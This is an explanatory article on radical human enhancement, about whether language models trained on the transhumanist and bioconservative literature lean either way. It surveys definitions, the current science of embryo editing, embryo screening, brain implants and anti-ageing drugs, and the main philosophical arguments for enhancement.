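# Radical human enhancement in AI training text: do language models lean transhumanist or bioconservative?

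## What is radical human enhancement, and who disputes it?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a human capacity beyond what health requires, or to give people a capacity that humans lack. One example is editing an embryo for higher intelligence, and a would-be parent might ask a chatbot whether that would be wrong. Philosophers, theologians, scientists and legislators have argued over such questions for decades without settling them. Their writing is part of the text on which developers train chatbots, so it will partly shape the chatbot's answer.

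Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from two camps. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and that doing so can be good. Bioconservatives hold, on religious or secular grounds, that society should restrain or forbid the use of technology to alter human nature. Many people belong to neither camp. The exact subject of the disagreement depends on what counts as an enhancement, which is hard to define.

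### Therapy and enhancement

Writers on ethics use "enhancement" more narrowly than everyday English, where it means any improvement. In the literature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) surveys, an enhancement is a biomedical intervention that improves someone's form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. This excludes allergy medicine that lets a wheezing person breathe normally, because it only restores health, and music lessons, because they are not biomedical. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) also count interventions that give a person a capability that unenhanced humans lack entirely.

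On this usage, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on its purpose. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Similarly, a laboratory might edit an embryo in much the same way to prevent a fatal childhood disease as to raise intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would make a law against "enhancement technologies" very hard to write, because developers of even the strangest enhancement can nearly always point to some medical use for it.

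The line between therapy and enhancement matters because many people see it as a moral boundary. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush, gave the common understanding of the two terms in its report *Beyond Therapy*. In the passage quoted in the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *therapy vs enhancement*, therapy means treating individuals who have known diseases, disabilities or impairments to try to restore them to a normal state.

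Vaccines are the standard problem for defining therapy as a return to normal function, meaning the level typical for a person's species, age and sex. People who get vaccinated are usually healthy already, and afterwards their bodies can fight off an infection that they could not have fought off before, or not as well. By this definition a vaccine goes beyond therapy, yet hardly anyone thinks that vaccinating a child falls outside medicine. The usual solution is to classify an intervention by its purpose instead of the level of function it produces. A vaccine then counts as medical because it guards against a diagnosable disease, while growth hormone for a child with normal hormone levels does not, because there is no disease to treat. This works for vaccines, but it makes the distinction depend on whoever defines diseases. If the medical profession came to regard a middling memory as a disorder,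 the same drug for improving memory would count as a treatment instead of an enhancement.

Philosophers disagree about whether vaccines are therapy or enhancement. Erler and Müller call the COVID-19 vaccines "therapeutic enhancements", a hybrid class of interventions that protect health by giving people something outside the normal human condition. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, allows that vaccination may be neither therapy nor enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, think it can be described as either a boost to the immune system or preventive therapy. They also question whether a treatment that gave an 80-year-old back the stamina, eyesight and reaction time of youth would be therapy or enhancement.

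Bostrom and Roache's most awkward case for the parent with the embryo concerns intelligence, measured on an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A neurological disease lowers a woman's IQ from 130 to 115. Curing her is therapy, although she was above average even while ill. Raising a man's IQ from its natural level of 70 to 85 is enhancement, even though he remains below average. Bostrom and Roache find it hard to see what ethical significance the two labels could have here.

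They favour enhancement, and they point out that the blurred line between therapy and enhancement is a problem only for people who want the line to matter morally. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, using one technology for both purposes does not remove the difference between the uses, or show that they deserve the same moral response. An edit intended to raise a healthy child's expected IQ from 100 to 130 is a fairly clear case of enhancement, even if similar cases are harder to classify.

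### How much, and of what kind

Enhancements also differ in size. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose definitions Blackford quotes, calls an enhancement moderate if it brings an ability to a level within or close to what humans can currently reach, and radical if it takes the ability far beyond that. Agar's markers for the present limit are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122. Blackford thinks people could argue over whether using drugs to run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds counts as radical, but that a runner with built-in technology and the acceleration of a cheetah clearly would.

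So the parent's question may or may not be about radical enhancement. A few extra IQ points would leave the child well within the present human range, while an intellect far beyond Einstein's would put the child outside it. Someone could approve of the first and be appalled by the second without contradiction.

Most radical enhancement is still only proposed, and much of the argument about it concerns four kinds. Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention or general intelligence through drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods.

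Radical lifespan extension would let people live for centuries. It has to target ageing itself, because curing individual diseases would extend life much less. According to Bostrom and Roache, curing all heart disease in the United States would add about 7 years to life expectancy, and curing all cancer would add about 3. If people's yearly risk of death stayed at its level from around age twenty, life expectancy would be about 1,000 years.

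Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that descendants inherit the change. Somatic editing, by contrast, changes the DNA of one person's body cells and is not supposed to affect anyone born later.

Merging with machines usually means using a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Some need surgically implanted electrodes, while others record from outside the skull. A paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thought regains an ordinary ability by extraordinary means, and Erler and Müller would also count this as a therapeutic enhancement. The most extreme form of merging is uploading, the proposed transfer of a whole mind to a computer.

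The line between using a machine and merging with it is not obvious. Erler and Müller don't count a calculator as an enhancement, because it does the sum for its user without changing the user's own mathematical ability. Bostrom and Roache accept that the concept needs some such restriction, since otherwise every technology would be an enhancement. But they ask where the line would fall in a range from laser eye surgery through contact lenses and glasses to software that enlarges the text on a screen.

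The four kinds overlap. Editing an embryo for intelligence, for example, is both germline editing and cognitive enhancement. Someone could object to germline editing because people not yet born would inherit the change, without objecting to cognitive enhancement.

### The two camps and their names

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his description of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Two British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, had expressed similar hopes in the 1920s, when they wrote about artificial wombs, bionic implants and using genetics to make people healthier and cleverer.

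The modern movement seems to have arrived at the name "transhumanism" independently of Huxley. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, gave the name to a philosophy of life in 1990, and he recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley's usage came to light only years later. Huxley used the word for humans who remain human, whereas More looks forward to people becoming posthuman. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes a posthuman as a being whose physical, cognitive and emotional capacities differ so much from ours that it is no longer unambiguously human.

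More later co-founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list was where many people first encountered these ideas in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more respectable in universities. By Bostrom's count, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in the mid-2000s. This small group wrote a great deal, much of it online.

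The name "bioconservative" comes largely from supporters of enhancement. The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, wrote of "bio-conservatives" and "bio-Luddites". Dale Carrico (2004), a rhetorician who also supported enhancement but disliked the transhumanist label, objected in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* that "Luddite" was an insult and usually inaccurate, since people who oppose one technology tend to rely gratefully on others. He proposed "bioconservatism" instead, defining it as hesitancy about technological development in general together with strong opposition to the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) lists Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, George Annas, Wesley Smith, Jeremy Rifkin and Bill McKibben as bioconservatives.

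The people on this list have different concerns. Kass, who chaired Bush's council, writes about human dignity and the wisdom he finds in revulsion. Fukuyama, also on the council, worries more about equal rights, and called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea". Annas, a bioethicist, proposed with two colleagues that the law should treat heritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. Other writers add the philosophers Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas to the list. *What is Bioconservatism?*, a historical study, distinguishes a more traditional strand from the one it finds in Habermas and Hannah Arendt, who defend the openness of human beings and the conditions that make an ethical life possible.

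Conservative critics describe their concerns a little differently. The New Atlantis' *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology* names three: that some research will break basic moral rules, that biotechnology will change how people think about family, work and achievement, and that it could end in a "posthuman" age. These concerns are about biotechnology, while Carrico's definition describes bioconservatives as hesitant about technology in general, a position that is much easier to mock. Anyone who learns what a bioconservative is from texts that use the word is quite likely to learn it from bioconservatives' opponents.

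### Left, right and in between

In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) finds people from the political left and right in both camps, and so treats "biopolitics" as a third axis alongside economic and cultural politics. Religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists both oppose the genetic modification of humans. Free-market libertarians and social democrats both support enhancement but disagree over whether the state should regulate it and pay for it. Hughes wrote in 2002 that most transhumanists had been libertarians until very recently, but the 2009 paper cites survey research in which progressives outnumbered libertarians two to one among self-described transhumanists.

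Hughes has a stake in this picture because he was trying to win the left over to enhancement. But The New Atlantis, a journal that publishes critics of enhancement, reviewed a book by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, and the review, *Bioethics Without Ethics*, repeats his observation that conflicts over biotechnology cut across normal political lines. Still, the new axis is not wholly independent of the old ones. Bostrom observes that transhumanism rarely goes with cultural conservatism, and More cites a 2005 pilot study in which religious attitudes were associated with lower acceptance of transhumanist ideas. There are Mormon transhumanists, but other Christian transhumanists are very rare.

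Many people hold some views from each side. Agar, for example, endorses moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. Carrico expected that many people would be bioconservative on some issues and not on others, and that most would sometimes feel drawn to both positions. A person might support longer lives for everyone but oppose interfering with embryos. Committed transhumanists and bioconservatives also agree on some points. Both condemn the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, and both think technology could transform the human condition in the twenty-first. According to Bostrom, both worry about medical side-effects, but bioconservatives worry more that the technology will succeed than that it will fail.

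### From text to learned values

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, is first trained on all this text and a vast amount of other text. In this stage, called pretraining, engineers gather documents, many of them from the web, and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The engineers' software then computes a penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and the procedure repeats over trillions of tokens.

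That procedure does not mark documents as right or wrong. Essays by Kass and More are just text to predict, and a model that predicts them well has learned a lot about how each man argues.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a sermon against designer babies or of a post to the Extropy Institute's mailing list, it will tend to write more of the same. It has no single stance on embryo editing (a stance is support for or opposition to a stated position), though it may well lean one way when the opening gives no hint.

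Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example conversations that show the kind of answer they want. Then human raters, or other models working from written guidelines, compare or grade its answers, and further training makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely. This training can affect the answer the parent gets even if hardly any of the examples mention embryos, because habits a model learns on one subject can carry over to another.

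A trained model has fairly stable tendencies in what it endorses, recommends or chooses. Those tendencies are its learned values, a term that does not assume the model has beliefs. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that gene editing for intelligence is permissible. That single answer is weak evidence of a learned value, but it makes sense to speak of one if the chatbot keeps to its position when the wording changes, when the question comes up during another task, and when it has to choose between two policies.

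Training text covers enhancement widely, from *Brave New World* in 1932 through decades of mailing lists, journals and government reports. But these documents contradict one another, and many of their authors were rebutting each other. A model that predicts them well can write either answer to the parent's question, so its skill at prediction doesn't determine which one the assistant will give. On many other subjects, wide coverage does lead to a settled answer. For example, thousands of documents agree on the boiling point of water at sea level, and a model that predicts them well will give the same figure.

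## What can be done today, and what is only proposed?

People disagree over whether a parent should edit an embryo for intelligence, but whether a clinic could do it is much less debatable. In late 2026 no clinic could do it safely, and nobody has shown that it would work. Among other kinds of enhancement, doctors already prescribe stimulants and some paralysed people have brain implants, while lifespans of centuries are still only proposed.

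### Editing an embryo

Embryo editing begins as ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. A clinician collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. An embryologist injects a gene editor with the sperm or soon afterwards. The classic editor is CRISPR-Cas9, a protein that uses a strand of RNA to find a matching DNA sequence and cuts both strands there. The embryo then repairs the break, ideally by copying a corrected template that the scientists supply. After five or six days, the embryo is a hollow ball of about 100 cells. The embryologist removes a few cells to check their DNA, and the parents can have the embryo implanted or frozen.

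When the edit itself goes wrong, it is commonly because the editor cuts in the wrong place, which geneticists call an off-target change, or because it cuts in the right place but the embryo repairs the cut badly. In 2020 the geneticist Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with one working and one faulty copy of a gene involved in hereditary blindness, to see whether the embryos would copy the working version. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the repair failed in about half of them. Some embryos lost long stretches of DNA, and some lost the entire chromosome.

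A third problem is mosaicism, where only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit, or different cells carry different edits. This is hard to detect because an embryologist can safely remove only a few cells. If one cell in ten has a bad edit and the bad cells are evenly mixed in, a sample of five cells will miss them about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Testing more cells would catch more errors but could destroy the embryo. In 2020 the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before implantation.

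Base editing, a newer method, avoids the double cut by nicking one strand and changing a single letter of the genetic code. Egli's team tried it on human embryos and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, they edited one gene that affects cholesterol and two that help to make haemoglobin while each embryo was still a single cell, then followed the embryos for six or seven days. In some experiments every cell ended up with the edit, and development looked normal. This fits the team's finding that early embryos repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably, as described in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

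But base editing still caused unintended large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR. The editor also altered additional sites as the embryos grew, which made some of them mosaics. The team's June preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, reported no large deletions, so news stories from that month make the method sound safer than the September account does. Most of the edited embryos in the preprint were also mosaics, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The preprint suggested that editing five to 12 hours after fertilisation would prevent this.

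Egli concludes that nobody can currently edit embryos safely enough to start a pregnancy. Stepan Jerabek, the paper's lead author, thinks the method is inherently risky because "in order to edit a gene, you first have to damage DNA".

### The children born in China

In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to resist HIV. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Like vaccination, the edit was meant to protect healthy children from a disease, so it is hard to classify as either therapy or enhancement.

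He told The New York Times in January 2026 that all three children were healthy. The lack of reported problems is weak evidence that embryo editing is safe, because there are only three children and, as Zimmer notes, nobody has independently evaluated their condition. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Scientific American that some people still take it as a sign of safety.

### Who would use it, and who is selling it

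The medical demand for embryo editing is small. IVF clinics can already test embryos for single-gene diseases and implant an unaffected one, so editing is most useful to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such diseases, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year could benefit. More couples could benefit elsewhere, perhaps 200 in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises one of the editing companies, would eventually extend editing to women who produce only a few embryos per cycle. But clinics would have to edit embryos before testing them, so they would also edit unaffected ones.

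Some supporters conclude from the small demand that enhancement is the real use. At a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement" and told the audience that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies.

Editing for intelligence is also difficult because thousands of genetic variants influence it, and most of the known ones each shift expected IQ by a fraction of a point. Egli guesses that scientists could combine three or four edits in one embryo, "maybe even five". Five perfect edits would therefore add a few IQ points at most. No existing method comes close to producing the intellect beyond Einstein's that the would-be parent in the previous section wants.

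Several companies are working on embryo editing all the same, and most of them describe their purpose as preventing disease:

- Preventive, which the scientist Lucas Harrington co-founded, had raised almost $30 million when it launched in 2025, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. It says it wants to find out whether the newest editors can safely correct devastating genetic conditions.
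- Origin Genomics launched in New York in March 2026, after the founder Cathy Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down. It says that it does only research, only in the United States, and that reducing mosaicism is one of its main goals. In September 2026 it was testing its technology on cells, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported.
- Bootstrap Bio is open about enhancement. Its website asks why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes.

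Estimates of when embryo editing will be ready vary widely. Berry thought that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Amato said in June 2025 that clinical use was three to five years away. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks. These estimates don't really conflict, because Berry was estimating how soon someone could try it, and the societies were estimating how soon anyone would know whether it was safe. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remains illegal in many countries, including the United States.

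### Choosing among embryos

Parents who want to influence a child's intelligence can already pay to choose among their embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to give a polygenic score for a trait such as height, heart disease risk or IQ. The parents then use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics, which sells such predictions, advertised on the New York subway in November 2025 with the slogan "have your best baby". According to Zimmer, geneticists have criticised its predictions for traits such as IQ as inaccurate.

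The likely gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts the trait. Siblings differ less than strangers do, and under standard assumptions the genetic scores of one couple's embryos have about 71% of the population's spread (one divided by the square root of two). The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is then roughly

gain = *i* × *r* × 15 × 0.71

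where *r* is the correlation between score and IQ, and *i* is how far the best of the batch lies above average in standard deviations. For five embryos *i* is about 1.16, and for ten it is about 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, *r* is about 0.22 and the best of five embryos gains a little under 3 points.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores of the time. Sellers are more optimistic. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect, an American company, was telling prospective customers to expect more than 6 points from the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, a gain that large requires a score that explains 13 or 14% of the variation and works as well between siblings as between strangers. Scores have improved since 2019, so this isn't absurd, but scores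 for cognitive traits usually predict worse within families. Even 6 points would be a moderate enhancement in Agar's sense, and because it is an average, many parents would get less or nothing.

### Connecting brains to computers

Implanted brain-computer interfaces work for a small number of very ill people. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. Patients have used them to move cursors, play computer games, control robotic arms and produce speech. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) describes a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. He was implanted with 256 electrodes, and the system turned his attempts to speak into a synthetic voice almost immediately. Listeners understood nearly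 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without it.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people had its device. The worldwide total then was probably about a hundred, including people in academic trials that began two decades earlier.

For a healthy person, these implants would be worse than the body's own abilities. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, a record at the time, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute, and a phone can transcribe it without surgery. To enhance anyone, an implant would have to outperform the voice, hands and eyes by enough to justify brain surgery. None of these trials was designed to show that, since they recruit people who have lost abilities, and there have been no trials of mind uploading.

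### Living longer

The best-studied drug candidate against ageing is rapamycin, which transplant patients take to suppress the immune system and which reliably lengthens the lives of mice. In *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, Moel and colleagues (2025) gave healthy older adults one of two low weekly doses or a placebo for 48 weeks, and 114 people finished. The drug didn't significantly reduce abdominal fat, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was too small and too short to show whether rapamycin helps people live longer.

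Other drugs have less evidence behind them. Researchers have wanted for about a decade to test the diabetes drug metformin against ageing in some 3,000 people, but in 2025 they still lacked the money for the full trial. Senolytics, which are meant to clear worn-out cells that no longer divide, did well in mice. But when Farr and colleagues (2024) tested a senolytic combination in 60 postmenopausal women, it made no difference to the trial's main measure of bone loss.

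Cell reprogramming is the more radical approach. Switching on four particular genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Switching them on briefly, or using only three of them, seems to make old mouse cells behave like younger ones without changing their cell type. Reprogramming that goes too far can cause tumours. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences announced that US regulators had cleared it to run a safety trial of a three-gene version in the eyes of people with damaged optic nerves.

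No drug or gene therapy has lengthened the lives of healthy people in a trial. Bostrom and Roache calculated that life expectancy would be 1,000 years if people did not age, but no one knows how to stop ageing.

### Drugs and brain stimulation for healthy minds

Cognitive enhancement is the only one of the four kinds that healthy people already practise in large numbers, and its measured effects are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of prescription stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations overall, and modafinil by about 0.12. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about 3 and 2 points, and they last only as long as the drug does. Amphetamine showed no clear benefit.

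Stimulants may also make people try harder without thinking better. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers difficult packing puzzles, which involved choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The volunteers spent more time and made more moves when they took stimulants, but the quality of their moves fell.

The effects of brain stimulation depend heavily on who receives it. Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025) passed a weak, randomly varying current through the scalps of young adults while they practised arithmetic over five days. Stimulation at the front of the head helped those whose frontal and parietal brain regions were weakly connected, a pattern that goes with slower learning. The study had 72 participants split into several groups, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

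### What someone could ask a chatbot about now

A healthy person can already act on a chatbot's advice about several of these interventions. Students ask about taking modafinil before exams, and hobbyists can buy home brain stimulation kits. Some doctors prescribe rapamycin to healthy people who hope to age more slowly, so a user might ask about doses and side effects. A couple going through IVF might ask whether an IQ score for their embryos is worth the price, or which embryo to choose. Someone with paralysis could ask how to join an implant trial.

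A parent who asks a chatbot about editing an embryo cannot yet buy the procedure. The chatbot can explain the risks of deletions and mosaicism, but it will probably be too hopeful if its training text covered base editing only through the news stories of June 2026. Beyond those facts, the parent is mostly asking for an opinion.

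## What is the case for radical enhancement?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Julian Savulescu, who all worked at Oxford in the 2000s, wrote many of the standard arguments for enhancement. They mostly assume the technology is safe and works, and ask whether people should want it. A chatbot could therefore accept everything geneticists say about deletions and mosaicism and still tell the parent that editing an embryo for intelligence would be good if it worked.

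### The value of posthuman lives

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, counts a being as posthuman if even one of three capacities is far beyond the present human range: cognition, emotion or healthspan, which is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Leaving aside cost, risk and the effects on society, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people already want to stay healthy, think more clearly and enjoy life more, and they go to great trouble and expense to do so.
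2. The people best placed to judge the value of having more of a capacity are those who already have a lot of it, and they usually want more still.
3. It would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the present human range ends.
4. So gains beyond that range would probably be valuable too, and some posthuman lives would be very good.

The evidence for the second premise is better for long life than for intelligence. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. For intelligence, he relies on his own impression that talented people are keener than others to develop their talents. He admits that some of them may be talented because they were keen to begin with.

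Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea beyond it, and the tribe could reasonably expect to find valuable things there. Similarly, posthumans could have many thoughts, feelings and ways of life that humans can't, and it would be surprising if humans already had all the best ones. By the same reasoning, some posthuman lives might be worse than any human life. He accepts this, since he claims only that some would be very good.

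One objection is that the person who wanted the better life might not survive the change. An ordinary man might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own, but if someone replaced his memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, he would arguably cease to exist. Bostrom replies that people could become posthuman without being replaced in this way. They could add capacities gradually and by choice, and keep their memories, their friends and many of their desires. Children change enormously when they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

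But parents know what adulthood is like, whereas nobody knows what it is like to be posthuman. Even if we could ask posthumans, their answers would be hard to interpret. Blackford points out that radical enhancement would change the values by which people judge it, so posthumans might approve of it partly because they had been enhanced. He thinks people probably have to decide by their present values, and that even those who like the idea of a radically enhanced future have some reason to go in small steps.

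### Posthuman dignity

Bioconservatives often object that enhancement would undermine human dignity. In his 2005 paper on the subject, Bostrom separates two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence and worthiness, which people have in very different degrees.

He argues that moral status depends on what a being is and what it could become, regardless of its ancestry or what caused its traits. Posthumans could therefore have it too. People who read, fly and live three times as long might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their moral status.

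Fukuyama worries more about people who remain unenhanced. He thinks that equal rights rest on an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X", and that abandoning this idea could deprive some people of their status. Bostrom replies that some people can gain moral status without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people.

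This history is only partly reassuring, because the newly included groups had the same range of abilities as everyone else, so it doesn't show how beings with far greater abilities would treat ordinary humans. Bostrom's other reply is that laws and institutions already protect people of very unequal abilities from one another. For example, the tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. That is a good answer for moderate enhancement, but posthumans could differ from humans much more than tall people differ from short people.

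Bostrom thinks posthumans might have more excellence than any human. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, which responds to a later essay of his, objects that he draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity but ignores Kolnai's warnings against that kind of posthuman world. In the 2005 paper, Bostrom concedes that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, which he would try to prevent through education and persuasion instead of a ban.

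### Freedom over bodies and families

People can support a right to enhancement without agreeing that posthuman lives would be good. Bostrom defends morphological freedom, which is people's freedom to decide which enhancements to apply to themselves, and reproductive freedom, which is parents' freedom to decide which reproductive technologies to use. He argues that people disagree deeply about enhancement, and that a liberal democracy should normally restrict these freedoms only when someone uses them to harm another person. On this view, governments should let adults decide, and normally let parents decide for their children, but forbid genetic changes that would really harm a child.

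Bostrom cites the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century as a warning against letting the state decide. The rulers in *Brave New World*, which critics of enhancement often invoke, deliberately stunt most people's minds and discourage independent thought, which is the opposite of what Bostrom proposes. He does set a limit for the most extreme cases, saying that anyone who wanted to create a being capable of taking over the planet would first have to make sure that its inclinations were humane.

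A large part of the bioconservative case is that parents who edit an embryo use their freedom to change someone who cannot consent. Enhancement could also hurt people who don't use it, if only the rich could afford it and they used it to get further ahead. Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, calls this one of the field's "well-worn objections".

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) answer the objection that enhancement would increase inequality by comparing enhancement to expensive AIDS treatments and to literacy. Some patients can't get the treatments, and only elites once had schools, but hardly anyone thinks the world would be better if nobody had been treated or had learned to read. Literacy is the better comparison because a more literate or cleverer rival for a job might leave someone worse off, whereas treating a rich patient does not harm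 a poor one. Bostrom and Ord suggest that governments could reduce the inequality by offering enhancement through public health care at an affordable price.

### Procreative beneficence

Reproductive freedom would allow parents to enhance a child. Savulescu went further in 2001 and argued that they should. According to his principle of procreative beneficence, people should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life.

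He starts with embryo screening, which couples use to avoid disease because disease tends to make a life go worse. Other genetic traits, including abilities above the normal human level, also affect how well a life goes, so parents have the same reason to select for them. A couple with five tested embryos would implant the one with the highest predicted IQ, if the embryos were otherwise alike and higher intelligence does tend to improve lives. Choosing among siblings would keep the child well within the human range. But the principle has no upper limit, so it would also favour a radically enhanced child if parents could have one and the child's life would be better.

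The main objection is that this demands far too much. Sparrow (2007) points out in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* that even very good parents don't do everything that would be best for the children they already have. Doing so would mean spending all their disposable income on the child's upbringing and teaching the child English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Nor does anyone expect couples to put off having children until their circumstances are ideal.

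Sparrow also accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Parents have some reason to choose an embryo whose life would go better, but they may also have reasons not to, such as wanting to leave the matter to chance. If they had an obligation, choosing a different embryo would be wrong, even though the resulting child would have no grounds for complaint, since it would otherwise never have existed.

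*The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) states the principle more modestly, as a "significant moral reason" to select the child who can expect the most wellbeing, though its title still calls this an obligation. Other reasons can outweigh a moral reason, so parents would no longer have to sacrifice everything else to it. This answers the objection about demandingness, but it also weakens the conclusion to the claim that the child's expected wellbeing matters a lot, which most opponents of enhancement would also accept.

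Another problem is deciding which life is best. Sparrow argues that if it is the most pleasant one, parents should want a child whose brain chemistry produces permanent ecstasy. If it is the one in which the most desires are fulfilled, they should choose a child with little ambition, who would be easy to satisfy. Savulescu thinks that the main theories of a good life all favour the same familiar traits, but Sparrow's examples suggest that they favour different traits once parents have enough control.

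### The reversal test

A parent might want a cleverer child and still fear that a cleverer population would make the world worse. Opponents of enhancement have suggested that more intelligent people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons. The reversal test checks such judgments for status quo bias, which is a preference for the current state of things merely because it is current.

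Bostrom and Ord begin with evidence that this bias is common. In one study they cite, economists asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a very reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, about 60% preferred to keep their service, and only 6% preferred the other group's. In the second group, 58% preferred to keep theirs, and only 6% preferred the more reliable service. Nobody can calculate the long-term effects of raising a population's intelligence, so people have to judge them partly by intuition, which the same bias could easily affect.

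The test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. Suppose someone believes that a safe, affordable treatment that raised average IQ from 100 to 105 on today's scale would have bad consequences overall.

1. Ask whether lowering the average to 95 would have good consequences.
2. If the answer is yes, the person's view is at least consistent.
3. If the answer is no, the person believes that 100 is better than the levels on either side of it. Ask why.
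4. If the person has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose someone thinks that society would be worse off if people were either slightly more or slightly less intelligent. On a graph of how well society goes at each level of intelligence, they are placing the present level at a peak. At most points on the graph, a small move in one direction would improve things. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were already at a peak, so Bostrom and Ord think that anyone who claims this owes an explanation.

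Evolution is one possible reason to think a trait is already at its best level. If hearts that were larger or smaller for the size of the body had worked better, natural selection would probably have produced them, so the present ratio may well be the best. Bostrom and Ord accept this for hearts but give four reasons to doubt it for intelligence. Modern life depends more on reading and abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did. Some disadvantages of a large brain have shrunk, because food is now easy to get and caesarean sections help with the birth of large-headed babies. The right combination of mutations may never have occurred. And evolution favours whatever helps genes to spread, which may be bad for people's wellbeing.

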